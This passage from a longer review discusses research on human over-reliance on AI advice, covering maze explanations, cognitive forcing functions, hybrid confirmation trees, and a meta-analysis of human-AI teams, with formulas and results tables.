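The AI's mistakes on the hard crop made people less willing to delegate the easy one, although its predictions for the easy crop were just as good. On average, those predictions were off by about 3 units or less, compared with 8 or 9 for people's own, so almost everyone would have done better by delegating.

For the hard crop, the fall from 78% to 73% could be due to chance, but the rise from 71% to 82% was statistically significant, which the researchers had not expected. Perhaps seeing the AI fail at the easy crop made its success at the hard one stand out. Participants in that group did report more confidence in its predictions for the hard crop, though they trusted the system less overall.

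Both tasks involved watering crops, so people had some reason to treat mistakes on one as evidence about the other. But they had already seen 30 rounds of evidence about each crop separately. If the effect extends to less similar tasks, it could distort comparisons between types of model, because a language model that does many jobs has more chances to fail at another task in front of its user than a decision tree that only scores loan applications.

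### When checking is cheaper than solving

Many experiments have found that explanations do little to reduce over-reliance. Helena Vasconcelos and her colleagues argue in *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* that this is often because checking an explanation takes about as much work as doing the task. They think people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, and follow the advice when checking isn't worth it.

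Suppose, for example, that a person has to find the way out of a maze, and an AI that is right 80% of the time suggests an exit. A right answer is worth 10 points to her, so following the advice without checking gains her 8 points on average. If she solves the maze herself, she always gets it right, but the effort offsets some of the 10 points. She can also check the path the AI gives to its exit and solve the maze herself only if that path is wrong.

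Suppose solving an easy maze takes her 1 point of effort and solving a hard one takes 4. Checking a highlighted path takes 1 point, but checking a path written out as "left, up, right" takes 3. In a hard maze with a highlighted path, she spends 1 point checking and, in the 20% of cases where the path is wrong, 4 more solving the maze. That averages 1.8 points, so checking leaves her with 8.2.

| | Follow | Solve alone | Check the path |
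|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze, highlighted path | 8 | **9** | 8.8 |
| Hard maze, highlighted path | 8 | 6 | **8.2** |
| Hard maze, written path | **8** | 6 | 6.2 |
| Hard maze, written path, right answer worth 30 | 24 | 26 | **26.2** |

The best choice in each row is in bold. The highlighted path makes no difference in the easy maze, because she would solve it herself. In the hard maze, it stops her from following wrong advice. The written path is too much work to check unless a right answer is worth more.

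In general, if a right answer is worth $V$, the AI is right with probability $a$, solving costs $s$ and checking costs $c$, checking is better than following when

$$c < (1-a)(V-s)$$

In the hard maze, this limit is 0.2 × 6, or 1.2 points. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the limit would be 0.3 points, and she would follow even the highlighted path without checking it. If this argument is right, people over-rely more on more accurate models, as they did in the comparison of classifiers with different accuracies.

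Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the path it gave went through a wall. They used the traditional measure of over-reliance.

In the first study, with 340 participants, highlighted paths reduced over-reliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares but not in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. The researchers had expected an effect at 25 by 25 too. Paths described in words led to more over-reliance than highlighted ones and were no better than showing the suggestion alone. In another study, 114 people followed fewer wrong suggestions when a right answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. Highlighted paths again reduced over-reliance in that study's hard mazes.

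The researchers also coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this display followed a wrong suggestion, but each saw only about three. The comparisons between displays also reused many participants, so the study of payments, which recruited new people, is the most useful repetition of the main result.

The account explains earlier failures well. To check an argument for an answer to a law school question, a reader has to do much of the work of answering the question. But mazes are an unusually favourable case for explanations, because a path that avoids every wall proves that the exit is right. Most explanations of classifiers don't prove that the prediction is right. A loan officer can check in seconds that a decision tree's prediction follows from its questions, but she can't tell from this whether the applicant will repay. A highlighted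 word in a hotel review is even quicker to read, but it is even weaker evidence that the prediction is right. To reduce over-reliance, an explanation has to make the answer easier to check, and making the model's calculation easier to check may not do that.

### Making people think first

Designers can push people to think before they accept advice, rather than make the advice easier to check. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways to do this, which they call cognitive forcing functions. People had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion, give their own answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

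The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and replaced it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Two other designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, one of them with a warning when the AI's confidence was low.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing functions |
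|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | | 64% | 48% |

The forcing functions reduced over-reliance in choosing which ingredient to replace (p = 0.003). For the whole decision, including the choice of replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people who used it with forcing functions still did much worse than people who had no AI.

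Forcing functions barely changed overall accuracy. Since the AI was wrong in a quarter of cases, the table implies that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its advice immediately, but only about 67% of the time with forcing functions. With forcing functions, people rejected more good advice as well as more bad advice, much like people who saw second opinions in Lu and colleagues' experiments.

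People rated the systems with forcing functions as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted and liked these systems slightly less, but those differences were not significant. Buçinca and colleagues nevertheless describe a trade-off between how much people like a design and how well it works, because people who trusted and liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. The causation could run the other way, since someone who catches an AI's mistakes has good reason to trust it less.

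To see who benefited, the researchers divided participants by need for cognition, a measure of how much people enjoy effortful thinking. Among those who enjoyed it more, forcing functions reduced the share of wrong ingredient choices they followed from 77% to 57%. Among those who enjoyed it less, the share fell from 50% to 37%, but this drop was not statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues warn that such designs could widen the gap between the two groups.

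This concern is reasonable, but the evidence for it is mixed. When the AI was wrong, the share of people who chose the right ingredient rose by about the same amount in both groups, from 8% to 29% in the first and from 9% to 26% in the second. The first group gained clearly more only on the whole decision. That group also liked and trusted the forcing functions less than the simpler designs, while the second group didn't mind them.

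The three forcing functions did not differ significantly from each other, so this experiment is not evidence that answering first works better than waiting. Other experiments on answering first have had conflicting results. Answering first made people less accurate in Tejeda and colleagues' photograph experiment, but it improved people's decisions in work by Green and Chen that Buçinca and colleagues cite. If answering first mainly makes people stick to their own view, it should help when the advice is poor and hurt when it is good.

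### Keeping the two judgements apart

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, suggest not showing people the advice. A person and a model judge the same case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the model's answer decides. The researchers call this procedure for combining judgements a hybrid confirmation tree, which is unrelated to decision-tree classifiers.

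If people are right with probability $p$, the model with probability $a$, and their mistakes are unrelated, the procedure is right with probability

$$pa + p(1-a)p + (1-p)ap$$

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the model are both right, where only the first person is right and the second agrees with her, and where only the model is right and the second person agrees with it. With people who are right 70% of the time and a model that is right 80% of the time, the total is 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168, or about 83%. This is better than one person or the model alone, but 38% of cases need a second person.

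Berger and colleagues applied the procedure to ten existing datasets with about 41,800 decisions, on tasks including diagnosing skin cancer, detecting deepfake videos and predicting rearrest. They paired people's unaided answers in every possible way and compared the results with the answers of people who had seen the model's advice. The procedure was more accurate on all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points on average. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

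The reason is how people handle disagreement. When the model was right and the first person wrong, people who saw its advice switched to it only 34% of the time, but an independent second person agreed with the model 71% of the time. When the model was wrong and the first person right, people who saw the advice kept their answer 80% of the time, while the second person rejected the model's answer only 47% of the time. The procedure therefore accepted more wrong advice but also more right advice, and the models were right in 77% of cases.

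The figures of 34% and 80% correspond to RAIR and RSR. Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory to separate people's skill at telling right advice from wrong from their general willingness to switch. With $H$ as the share of right advice people accept when they disagree with the model, $F$ as the share of wrong advice, and $z$ as the function that turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, the two measures are

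$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

A $d'$ of zero means no skill at judging advice, and a positive $c$ means people tend to keep their own answer. The average figures, 0.34 and 0.20, give a $d'$ of about 0.43 and a $c$ of about 0.63, so people had a little skill and a fairly strong tendency to keep their own answer. If they had lost this tendency without getting better at judging advice, both RAIR and RSR would have been about 0.59. The model disagreed with people and was right in 21% of all cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13%, so accuracy would have risen by about two percentage points.

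These estimates probably understate how often people switch to the model's answer. In four of the datasets, different people worked with and without advice, so the researchers had to infer the rate of switching. If everyone working alone gave the same answer as the model on a case, the researchers recorded the rate as zero, even though nobody needed to switch.

The comparison also favours the new procedure because it uses a second person in up to half of the cases, while the alternative relies on one person throughout. Nobody in these datasets acted as a real tie-breaker, and someone in that role might decide differently after learning that a colleague and a model disagree. A live trial that gave both methods the same amount of staff time would be a better test.

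The procedure also needs people who are reasonably good at the task. For hotel reviews, where people do little better than chance, the formula gives about 70%. Lai and Tan's participants scored higher, at 74.6%, when they saw the support vector machine's predictions and knew its accuracy.

The ten datasets include advice from a support vector machine, a logistic regression, convolutional networks and language models. The procedure did better than ordinary advice with all these models, but each came with its own task and participants. Two of the datasets, Bansal and colleagues' beer and book reviews, used the same type of transformer, which was equally accurate on both. The procedure brought a clear gain for books but not for beer, so the task alone can change the result.

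### Evidence across many experiments

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people working without it, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39).

People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when people were better at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This fits Berger and colleagues' finding that people stick to their own answers, which does little harm when those answers are usually right but a lot when the model is more accurate. It also fits the oil-drilling game, where players without advice beat the model and did better still with its advice.

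The benchmark is demanding because it is the higher of the person's and the AI's scores in each experiment. Sometimes that score is higher only by luck, which makes the combination look a little worse than it is. The average also covers many tasks and kinds of AI, so it can't show whether people work better with a decision tree than with a neural network.

Reviews of reliance haven't filled this gap. Raees and Papangelis list the models used in some of the studies they review, but model type isn't a main dimension of their analysis. They describe another review, by Raees and others, as an analysis of the participants and tasks in such experiments.
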